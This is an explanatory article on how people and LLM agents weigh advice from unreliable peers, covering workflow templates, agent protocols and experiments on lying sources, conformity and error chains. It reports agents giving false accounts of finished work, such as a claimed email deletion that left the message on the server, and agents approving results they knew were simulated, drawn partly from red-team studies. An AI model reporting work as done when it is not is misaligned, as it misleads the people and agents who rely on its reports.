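People also check less when checking takes more effort, and a bad answer takes as much effort to check as a good one. In the logs Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. To verify the rest, a user would usually have had to find a source first. In an experiment cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), consumers who researched products with an LLM-based search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low.

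References make an answer easier to check, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which users tended to trust answers with references even when the sources were fabricated or irrelevant. Another approach, known as cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer. Biswas and Lin cite experiments on such measures, which may reduce overreliance but require more effort from the user.

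### Misuse and disuse

Automation research uses the word misuse for relying on a system too much and disuse for relying on it too little, terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley made standard. The acceptance threshold makes both terms precise. In the spare-part example, where the threshold was 0.7, ordering the suggested part when it has a 0.6 probability of being right is misuse, and buying the universal part instead when that probability is 0.8 is disuse.

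An acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell misuse from sound reliance. People in the chat logs accepted 71.3% of the checkable answers they replied to, which would be sensible if most of the answers were right and the stakes were low. The experiment by Jones and colleagues is better evidence of misuse, because the students in the third group knew the model's record and had a clear task, to find the right answer, though they got no bonus for it.

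Disuse is just as well documented. People often avoid betting on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms a human forecaster. This is known as algorithm aversion. *The Decision to Verify* also cites a study in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than people.

People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how its advice affects their decisions. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated LLM advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their decisions about donating money were no different whether they got advice from an LLM, a person or no one.

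### People and models on similar tasks

No published study appears to have given people and AI agents the same task with the same unreliable adviser. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) comes closest. It adapted two earlier experiments on people for eight LLMs and compared the LLMs' results with the published results for people.

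In the first, the LLMs rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. All eight gave the human expert higher ratings on average, and five did so on every task. The original human participants favoured the human expert on 77% of the tasks.

In the second experiment, each LLM saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet 100 dollars on one of them for the next prediction. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an LLM that followed the records would have bet on it half the time. The models bet on it 69.9% of the time when predicting student performance, and they favoured it on the other five tasks too. People in the original study had tended to avoid the algorithm after seeing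 it err.

Bo and colleagues' main results suggest that LLMs resemble people in the trust they state but differ in the bets they make. The comparison is loose because the LLM tasks differ from the original ones and an LLM doesn't gain or lose real money. The models date from 2024, so the size of the bias may differ in current ones.

People and LLMs also respond differently when an adviser disagrees with them. Yaniv's judges held on to their first estimates, whereas *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the LLMs it tested gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answer. People's bias towards their own view gives them some protection against wrong advice, but it also makes them ignore good advice.

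### What a person may have that an agent lacks

People visibly question a minority of AI answers, and they question hedged answers only slightly more often. They weigh advice when they have their own view or have seen the adviser's record, but without either, they follow wrong answers about as readily as right ones.

Background knowledge allowed Yaniv's judges to favour the better advice. An LLM has plenty of general knowledge, but it may lack information about the particular machine, customer or office that an answer concerns. It may also fail to use the knowledge it has. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, some receiving models gave up right answers to questions they could reliably solve alone.

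A person who has been misled can also remember who misled them. An agent that starts each task with a fresh input remembers this only if its harness stores it. Chu and Huang found that models do respond to a partner's record when they receive one. The record needs to include outcomes as well as past answers, because the participants who received no feedback had a full history of conversations and learned nothing useful from it. An agent in the middle of a chain may never find out the outcomes.

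People also usually have a stake in the outcome, since they may have to pay for a wrong part or explain it to a manager. There is only weak evidence that this alone changes how they weigh advice. Yaniv's participants underweighted advice despite their bonuses, and Bailey and colleagues found that payment for accuracy had no independent effect on how much weight people gave advice. A stake may matter more because it makes a person aware of the consequences of a mistake. An orchestrator can give a subagent the same information by stating what a wrong part would cost when it instructs the subagent to order a part.

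## What deployed agent systems and their protocols show

Telling an agent the consequences of a mistake helps only if the system has a step where the agent, or another component, can question a doubtful answer or hold it back. Published designs show how often builders include such a step, and recorded runs show whether agents question answers on their own.

### Where workflow designers put a person

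Users of the automation platform n8n build workflows by connecting on-screen blocks called nodes. One node might receive an email, the next pass its text to a language model, and a third post the model's summary in a chat channel. Users share workflows as templates, which are files that list the nodes, their settings and their connections.

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public templates with at least one LLM component, after removing duplicates and templates with fewer than two working nodes. They used a program to follow the connections from each LLM node for up to six steps and check whether the node's output could reach an external action, such as sending a message or writing to a database. The program then sorted the templates by what lay between the LLM node and the action.

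| Between the model's output and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logic, such as a parser or a branch | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Nothing detected | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No traceable LLM node | 372 | 6.2% |

The 2.8% is a share of all templates, including those whose output never reaches an external action. Among the 4,268 templates whose output does reach one, 3.9% had a human approval step. A template counted as human-approved if any of its paths to an external action had that step, even if others did not.

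The program looked for explicit signs of approval, such as an approval node or the phrase "wait for approval", so it could miss other kinds of human control. For example, one template in the study sorts incoming Gmail messages, has GPT-4 write replies and saves them as drafts. The mailbox owner still has to send the drafts, but the template contains no approval step. The share of workflows in which a person sees the output before it has consequences is therefore probably higher than 2.8%.

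The templates show what a designer connected, but not how often anyone runs the workflow, what the model produces or whether a company adds an approval step before using it. Public templates may lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and many production workflows are private. Most of these templates also aren't fully agents. An LLM that labelled each template's main task put only 16.6% under planning or agentic execution, and its labels matched a manual check in 192 of 200 cases. The study is better evidence of how rarely designers build in human approval than of how one agent treats another's answer.

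The automatic logic in the largest group often checks form. In an invoice template that Tang and colleagues examined closely, software turns a scanned invoice into text and Claude extracts the vendor and the amounts. Code then repairs the format, removes duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person on Slack, who can approve the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. But if Claude misreads the total on a new invoice, the result can be well formed and match no earlier entry, so the automatic checks may miss the error.

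Retries have a similar limit. Tang and colleagues found platform-level error handling in 1,829 templates and could trace it to an LLM's output in 684, or 11.4% of the whole collection. The most common forms were settings that let a workflow continue after an error or repeat a failed step. A retry helps if the model's server doesn't respond. But if the model returns a wrong part number in the right format, the step counts as successful and the workflow moves on.

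### Missing checks in recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, presents the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Human experts helped define its 14 types of failure using 150 traces, which are complete logs of runs. When they tested whether they could apply the types consistently, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM then applied the labels to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

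Of the labelled failures, 6.8% were failures to ask for clarification, where an agent went ahead with an unclear request. Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2%, and incorrect verification, where an agent checked a faulty result and passed it, made up 9.1%.

These are shares of failures, so they don't mean that agents skip a needed question in 6.8% of runs. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often a request was unclear enough to need a question. The labels also don't show how often an agent asked or checked when it could safely have gone ahead.

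The models in the Berkeley traces were from the GPT-4 generation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to runs by three newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

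The gap between failed and successful runs is large, but some of it follows from the definition. If an agent approves a wrong final result, the run fails and is also labeled as containing a bad check. More surprisingly, half of the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B contained a bad check, so a run can recover from one or succeed despite it. The paper's overall percentages for each type of failure are identical to the Berkeley figures, so they can't count as a second measurement, and the comparison is not a full replication.

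Sometimes a system's layout prevents agents from checking earlier agents' work. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, a sequence of agents arrived at a confident probability although no later agent had checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The later agents had no way to go back and check, so the log can't show whether they would have asked about the evidence if they could.

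### What newer agents do with a peer's claim

Agents had more opportunity to check answers in the experiments reported in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026). The experiments included more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents ran in three widely used harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked in its own container with private documents and tools, and represented its own principal (a person or organisation). It could list the other agents, send them messages and wait for replies.

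Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

In one run, an agent had to report the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, which was played after its model's training data ended. Only one of its peers had web access. That peer replied that its lookups were blocked, and the run ended without an answer. The peer's built-in web tool had refused two requests, but the peer had never tried a request from the command line, which worked for another agent in a similar run. The receiving agent could have sent one message asking which methods its peer had tried, which might have exposed the mistake.

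Skipping a check can be reasonable, though. In another run of the same task, different peers sent a coordinator quotations from a Guardian live blog and a FIFA match report. The coordinator filed the result without opening any of the sources, and the result was correct. The classification lists this as a verification failure. Judged by expected loss, however, accepting the answer may have been sound, since separate reports agreed and each quoted its source. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not calculate the resources a check would have used or the losses it would have prevented in each run.

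The agents did question some answers. A shopping agent needed eight tents, and the merchant's agent told it that only two display units were left and that new stock would take 18 days. The shopping agent pointed out that a public warehouse board listed an earlier shipment of the same tent, and it asked for the exact stock. When the merchant's agent refused to give the number, the shopping agent had no useful next step. It recorded that no purchase was possible, although the warehouse had 40 tents.

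A security analyst's agent objected to an error but still left a misleading record. Its evidence showed that an intruder had used one machine, but the lead agent had isolated another. The analyst's agent asked the lead to isolate the right one, and the lead refused. The text of the analyst's report described the conflict and named the right machine, but the field for the isolated machine contained the lead's choice. Software that read only that field would have missed the objection.

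These cases resemble the gym run, in which the checking agent wrote that the distances were simulated and approved them anyway. They also narrow the headline finding, because agents did question each other and compare claims with records they already had. The agents did not go back to a source to test a claim, and in some scenarios they could not have, because only one agent had access to the web or the relevant documents.

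Some agents kept asking questions after it had become useless to do so. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe coordinators that kept repeating a request after a peer had replied that the information was unavailable. In some larger teams, the agents went on asking one another until the run ended without a result.

The wording of a task strongly affected whether an agent asked at all. In the legal scenarios, lead agents were much more likely to contact a colleague when the assignment named the documents that the colleague held. In one run, the lead wrote in its memorandum that an expert report had not been provided, although a listed colleague had it and the lead had never messaged that colleague.

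Shekkizhar and colleagues used analysis agents to tag the runs and had people verify the most important tags. They claim that certain failures occur but don't estimate how common they are in general. Each model ran in a harness suited to it, so the results can't separate the model's effect on behavior from the harness's. The finding that no agent went back to a source covers more than any single case, but it depends partly on the tagging having missed no exceptions.

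### Work reported as done

A report that a task is complete is particularly difficult for a receiving agent to handle, because it usually gives the agent no reason to look further. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documented cases in which such reports were false. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, chat access, memory and control of their own virtual machines. The study was meant to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur.

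One researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, asked it to keep the password secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After several proposals, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset had cut off Ash's own access to the mail but had not deleted the copy on the server.

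Ash described the episode in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Acquaintances of the researchers later told them that another agent had put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The list no longer exists, so no one can examine what that agent had read or checked. But its entry repeated the false report of the deletion as fact, when the email was still in the mailbox.

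In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for all the emails of the past 12 hours. Jarvis listed six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check the list, it returned 18 conversations. The researcher was testing whether Jarvis would disclose private mail, not whether its answers were complete, but the exchange shows that one follow-up can recover information an agent has but left out. A receiving agent with only the first list would have had no visible sign that twelve conversations were missing.

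Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a similar false report in a contract negotiation with newer models. A specialist agent wrote that a document was approved and filed, but its lead found no approval record in the agreed location. Looking there tested the claim directly and took far less work than repeating the negotiation. Similarly, opening the mailbox showed that Ash's report of the deletion was wrong, whereas asking Ash again might only have produced the same report.

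### What an answering agent can put in a message

Agents from different developers need a common format to exchange such reports. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, provides one. An agent that accepts a request can open a task with a status. In the 2025 versions of the specification, a task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, rejected or canceled. It can also pause because the answering agent needs authorisation or more input. Results come back as artifacts, which can contain text, files or structured data.

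Suppose an agent that orders spare parts asks a supplier's agent which bearing fits a pump. The task's status starts as "submitted" and changes to "working". The supplier's agent finds two versions of the pump with different bearings, so it changes the status to "input-required" and asks for the serial number. The ordering agent sends the number under the same task identifier. The status returns to "working" and then changes to "completed", with the part number in an artifact.

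If a person had made the request, a chat program could display the question, and the person could go and read the serial number on the pump. When the caller is an agent, its harness passes the question to the model, which may find the number in a maintenance record. If the agent is working for another agent, it can pause its task and pass the question up, and the next agent may do the same until the question reaches an agent that knows the answer, or a person.

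The model can also guess a plausible serial number. The supplier's agent then receives input in the expected form, resumes work and completes the task. Its answer is accurate for the guessed number rather than for the actual pump, but the status history is the same as if the ordering agent had read the number off it.

The "input-required" status is useful for ambiguous questions if the answering agent notices the ambiguity. It is less suited to finished but doubtful answers. The "completed" status means that the agent has stopped working on the task, regardless of how likely its answer is to be right. If the supplier's agent is only 60% sure of the part number, it can say so in its message, but the 2025 specifications have no standard field for confidence or supporting evidence. The ordering agent also cannot reopen a completed task to question the result, so it has to start a new task, which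 can refer to the old one.

Developers can add their own fields to the metadata of A2A messages, tasks and artifacts. Two companies could agree on a confidence field with values from 0 to 1. Without such an agreement, a receiving agent may ignore the field or misread it. A value of 0.6 could be the model's own estimate, the share of past answers that were right, or the similarity between the question and a retrieved document.

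The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, mainly connects AI applications to tools and data. A tool's response contains its content and can carry an error flag. Like the retries on n8n, the flag covers failed calls, so a wrong answer can arrive without it. The 2025 versions have no standard confidence field. They allow a priority value between 0 and 1 on a piece of content, but this rates the content's importance, not its likelihood of being true. An optional timestamp for the last change could help a receiving agent recognise an outdated catalogue.

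MCP also lets a tool's server ask for missing information during a call. Under the specification, the request goes to a user, who can provide the information, decline or cancel. Without a user, developers have to decide what responds instead. If their harness lets the model respond, the model can guess, as it can under A2A.

Time limits can also keep an answer from arriving. In one legal scenario, Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a lead agent wait four times for the other agents and then file its memorandum. The agent with the main expert report tried to send its assessment, but the exchange closed before the message went through. Lead agents filed early more often as teams grew. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, current A2A systems can't distinguish an agent that is still working from a deadlock in which agents are waiting for each other. A waiting agent therefore can't tell whether or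 when an answer will come.

### What researchers recommend

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude from these failures that developers should build checks into the rules of the exchange instead of relying on agents to start them. In the runs they studied, such checks worked where the system enforced them. For example, one software task automatically compared two sets of results and rejected them if they differed too much. The researchers also propose, but did not test, standard fields for an agent's capabilities, the origin of its information and what it may disclose. Outcomes did not change systematically when they replaced the A2A connection with a direct relay, so a new format may achieve little unless agents or the software around them act on what it contains.

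*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends checking evidence, keeping disagreements visible and having people review high-risk cases. Its classification of communication failures comes only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often agents reach right answers without these measures.

A company can impose such rules on its own agents, but it has less power over a supplier's. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to examine this problem. The resulting framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. It is a guide to decisions based on existing research and consultation with practitioners, and it contains no new measurements of how agents behave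 and no policy recommendations.

In what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If its ordering agent relies on its catalogue agent, the organisation can inspect both agents' logs, record past errors and require a check before expensive orders. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. A buyer cannot change a supplier's agent, and the two may have different interests, so the rules must include any requirement to provide sources or keep records. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority, and the buyer may have no agreement to rely on.

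Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to identify which of these situations its system is in, choose controls it can apply, and then decide whether to deploy the system. The ordering agent's fallback therefore matters more when the supplier's agent belongs to someone else. The buyer can't force that agent to answer a second question or reveal how it found the part number, but the buyer can still look the number up elsewhere, order the universal part or hold the order for a person.

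## Experiments in which agents receive wrong answers without warning

A buyer's agent will use a fallback only if it notices that an answer may be wrong. Logs of deployed systems don't reliably show how often agents notice, because nobody controls which answers are wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong answers, give the receiving agent no warning and count how often it accepts them.

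### A source that sometimes lies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on several of the company's Claude models. A listening agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. All its information comes from four scouts, which are scripts rather than models. Each scout reports on part of this world, such as the speed on certain routes, and the parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. The listener gets no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

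Overlap between the scouts' reports makes it possible to identify the liar. Suppose traffic on the north road moves at 60 km/h. Scouts A and B truthfully report 60, and scout C reports 15. C is more likely to be the liar because it contradicts two other scouts. If only A and C had covered the road, their reports alone would not show which of them was lying.

Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, including contradictory ones. In the example, it estimates 45 km/h for the north road and picks the slower south road. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's reports once they have contradicted those of two other scouts, so it ignores C from then on and takes the north road.

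As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 0.85, while that of the mid-sized Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies in each of four scenarios.

Mythos 5 therefore did not accept every report as true, even without a warning. But its accuracy does not show whether it worked out who was lying, because a listener that simply used the middle report instead of the average would also have settled on 60 km/h. That listener would have no reason to doubt C about a road that only C had seen.

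### A lone agent that is right

Anthropic's companion experiment uses what psychologists call a hidden profile. The facts that all members of a group share point to the wrong choice, and facts that only individual members hold point to the right one. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. All four know that the first house is cheaper and larger, but only one has the survey showing that the house's foundations are failing.

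In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a decision about hiring, investment or property and then voted for one of two options. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of the Mythos 5 groups. It did so in only 17 to 36% of the groups running other models, below the 50% expected from tossing one coin for the whole group. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

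Some of these failures may not be the fault of the receiving agents. The agent who held the decisive fact may never have mentioned it, or may have dropped it once the others seemed to agree. Both happen in human groups, and a count of votes can't distinguish them from cases in which the others heard the fact and disregarded it. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the scout experiment about how agents treat what they are told.

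Together, the two experiments are evidence against simply making agents more suspicious. If a developer told agents to discount any report that conflicts with the majority view, the listener would ignore scout C and choose better routes, but the house buyers would ignore the survey and buy the wrong house. Telling agents to give more weight to a report that disagrees with the majority would have the opposite effect in both cases.

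A more precise rule might handle both cases: a receiving agent could give a lone report less weight only when the agents who disagree were in a position to know. Scout C's report would then get less weight, because it contradicts what two others report about the same road. The survey would not, because the other agents know nothing about the foundations, so it contradicts only their conclusion and none of their facts. Anthropic did not test such a rule. It points instead to human institutions such as reputation, which make trust depend on the source.

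### When every peer gives the same answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give up a correct answer to a simple visual question when everyone around them gives the same wrong one. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same effect in LLMs. In one example, a model correctly answered "Peterhouse" on its own but switched to "King's College" when the other speakers in a conversation gave that answer.

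*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares the harm and benefit of seeing peers' answers. Four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and then answered again. The peers were either all correct, all wrong with the same answer, or split. The table gives the share of correct answers the models abandoned and the share of wrong answers they corrected.

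| Model | Right answers abandoned, split peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, split peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

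Compared with a split panel, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate at which models were misled by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate at which they were corrected by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But the split panel favored the right answer, because three of its six peers gave that answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. It was therefore already helping models keep right answers and correct wrong ones.

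When only unanimous peers are counted, the comparison is 62.9% against 51.5%. Part of that gap may come from difficulty, since the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen followed a unanimous panel almost every time, whether the panel was right or wrong, while Gemma rarely changed its answer in either case. Neither was very good at distinguishing useful corrections from misleading ones.

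Some of the changes were unrelated to the peers' answers. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral and Llama changed about 44%.

Labels such as "team leader" had a smaller effect than agreement. When one peer in a split panel had such a label, models abandoned 20.6% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% without it. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of labelled peers from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. But the unlabelled peers always gave the opposite answer, so each added label also moved one vote to the labelled peers' side, and the test can't show how much of the increase came from the labels.

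Qu and colleagues also tried two common prompts. Without them, models abandoned 63.9% of their right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one. Telling models to reason step by step cut this share to 36.5%, but they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Telling them to reconsider at the end mostly made them return to their first answer. This cut the share of right answers abandoned to 41.2%, but it also lowered the share of mistakes they corrected when their peers were unanimously right, from 52.7% to 33.4%.

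*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why such a trade-off is hard to avoid. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right. To block the harmful changes and keep the useful ones, a system has to identify which first answers were right, and the models Hu tested did this only imperfectly.

It is easier to change what the agent sees before it revises. In Hu's tests, a unanimous wrong panel led to about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one. It is less clear whether a single dissenter is enough to reduce these changes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites work on visual tasks in which even a small share of right answers among peers made models conform less. It also cites work on multiple-choice questions in which one correct ally made most models conform more.

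Hu also let groups of agents revise their answers in response to each other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71 to 100% of the time, compared with 0 to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. A unanimous answer from such a group is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers would be.

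The two studies share an author and used the same four small models from 2024, so neither independently confirms the other. Newer models may behave differently.

### An error planted early in a chain

In conformity experiments, the agent judging a wrong answer sees it directly, but in a chain, later agents see only what earlier agents produced from it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through four agents that turned company filings into financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced a text of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. After the extraction, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total, shifting amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

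Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with an example in which a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer blames the increase on supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

When all four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. Most of the rest disappeared at the writing step, where the share still present fell from 92.2% to 65.9%. The writing agent probably dropped these figures while condensing the analysis, not because it detected an error.

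This is weak evidence that the agents were too trusting, because they could not check the figures. The analyst worked only from the researcher's output, and the reviewer did not have the source filings. Singh and Pawar also asked separate models to look for suspicious figures in the researcher's output, again without the filings. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the false figures, GPT-4o 72.0% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. When GPT-4o checked the final report instead, it found only 50.9%. Models can evidently spot many implausible figures when told to look, and they do better before another agent has built on those figures. But a model that flagged every figure would score 100%, and Singh and Pawar do not report false alarm rates for these models.

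In another version of the chain, a program compared the figures with reference values at every handoff and passed corrections to the next agent. Only 16.2% of the false figures then survived. The first check caught 75.4% of them, and all three together caught 76.9%. In 87 of 266 interventions, however, the next agent dropped the false figure but did not use the correct one.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because a single check at the end left 58.4% of the false figures in place. Their design doesn't support that conclusion, since the final check could detect errors but not correct them and so had almost no way to reduce the number that survived. In their first experiment, a similar program detected 67.1% of the false figures in the final report. Letting it send the report back might have removed many of them. Checking early does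 mean that less work has to be redone.

Errors can also shrink along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B made on their own in 500 chains, where each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. In three-agent chains, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

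Factual accuracy, however, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The scoring may explain part of the difference between the two measures. A claim counts as unsupported if it has no close match in a list of reference facts, so an agent can improve that score by deleting a true claim that isn't on the list. Still, accuracy fell by only two points over three agents, much less than "snowball" suggests. Unlike the agents in the financial chain, these had the original question and could work out an answer themselves.

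### Working out which peer is reliable

A receiving agent that has dealt with the same peers before may be able to judge them by their record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that small models often fail to use such a record. They gave models a history of past questions and peer answers, and trained them with rewards for correct final answers. After training, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 73.0% on a set of maths problems when only one of its two peers was right. When both were wrong, it scored 5.4%, although the same model trained without peers scored 64.9%. The training probably encouraged the model to copy its peers, since one peer had always been right and copying was an easy way to earn the reward.

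Zhou and colleagues' method, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two steps. In the main experiments, the model first sees only five past questions and four peers' answers to them, and it writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been. It then sees the summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because the model doesn't see the new answers in the first step, it can't judge a peer by how convincing its latest answer sounds.

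The history doesn't show which past answers were right, so the model has to judge them from its own knowledge. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the larger models still identified the reliable peer at least 85% of the time. Two small Qwen models did so only 40 to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

In the hardest version of the task, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with small errors in their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues then reversed the roles for the new question only, so that the peer with the good record was wrong and one with a bad record was right. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, when the models saw the peers' answers without their reasoning:

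| Model | Alone | With peers, no record | With summary of record | With summary, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini gained 11.1 points over working alone when the trusted peer was right and lost 38.9 when the peer was wrong. Using the summary therefore helps Gemini only if the trusted peer is wrong on fewer than about 22% of questions. GPT-5-mini gained little when the peer was right and lost little when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini relied more on its own checking of the answer.

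The test set had only 90 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 1.1 points and small differences are weak evidence. The gains were also smaller under more ordinary conditions, when four different models answered as well as they could. In that setting, GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% with no record and 83.3% with the summary.

### How far scripted sources resemble real ones

Qwen2.5-7B can fairly be described as accepting whatever it receives when six peers agree. But Mythos 5 discounted a lying scout without being warned, and Gemma-2-9B ignored even good advice. Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have incentives and that consensus isn't proof, but isn't disposed to act on this unprompted. That seems too strong for Mythos 5, given its results. The problem with most of the other models is better described as poor selection, since they accept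 too many wrong answers and also reject or overlook useful ones.

Real sources are in some ways harder to judge than the scouts. The honest scouts never made mistakes, so a contradiction always meant someone had lied. Two honest real agents can disagree because one has read an older web page, and a rule that excludes any source contradicted by two others could then discard the only up-to-date source. The lying scout also lied at a fixed rate, but a real agent makes more mistakes on hard questions, and other agents may well make the same mistakes on those questions.

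The scouts' reports also overlapped by design, whereas an orchestrator usually gives each subagent a different part of the work, so it often has only one answer to each question. An agent that receives a single part number has nothing to compare it with, so the skill Mythos 5 showed in the scout test would be of little use.

Qu and colleagues' simulated peers gave answers without reasons, which may make models look more gullible than they are. Real agents often explain their answers, giving the receiving agent something to examine. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that explanations can help. When both peers were wrong, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 48.7% on the maths problems if the peers showed their reasoning and 5.4% if they didn't. But the model tested with reasoning had also trained on peers that showed it, so the training may explain some of the difference.

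The conformity tests also allowed the models only to keep or change their answers. A model couldn't ask its peers how they had reached theirs or look up the correct answer.

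## Experiments in which checking has a price

Two experiments from 2026 let agents pay to check a partner's work, so the results can show whether an agent checks too little or too much.

### An escape room with one scripted teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had four agents, A to D, play a series of escape-room games. The password has four parts, and each agent starts with the puzzle for only one of them, a sum with one- or two-digit numbers. For the other three parts, an agent sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

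In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password for the whole team. If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one surviving agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left, and one that dies scores zero.

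Suppose A sees that B, C and D have each endorsed an answer to its own puzzle. If A volunteers immediately, it keeps its four coins but risks its life on three answers it hasn't seen. If A checks D's puzzle first, it has three coins left and knows more. But if no other agent volunteers in that round, each of the four has a one-in-four chance of dying.

The same model plays A, B and C. D is a script, and Chen chooses in advance which games it will answer wrongly. The other agents never learn directly that D made a mistake. They can infer it if one of them checks D's puzzle and gets a different result, or if a volunteer dies, which means some part of the password was wrong.

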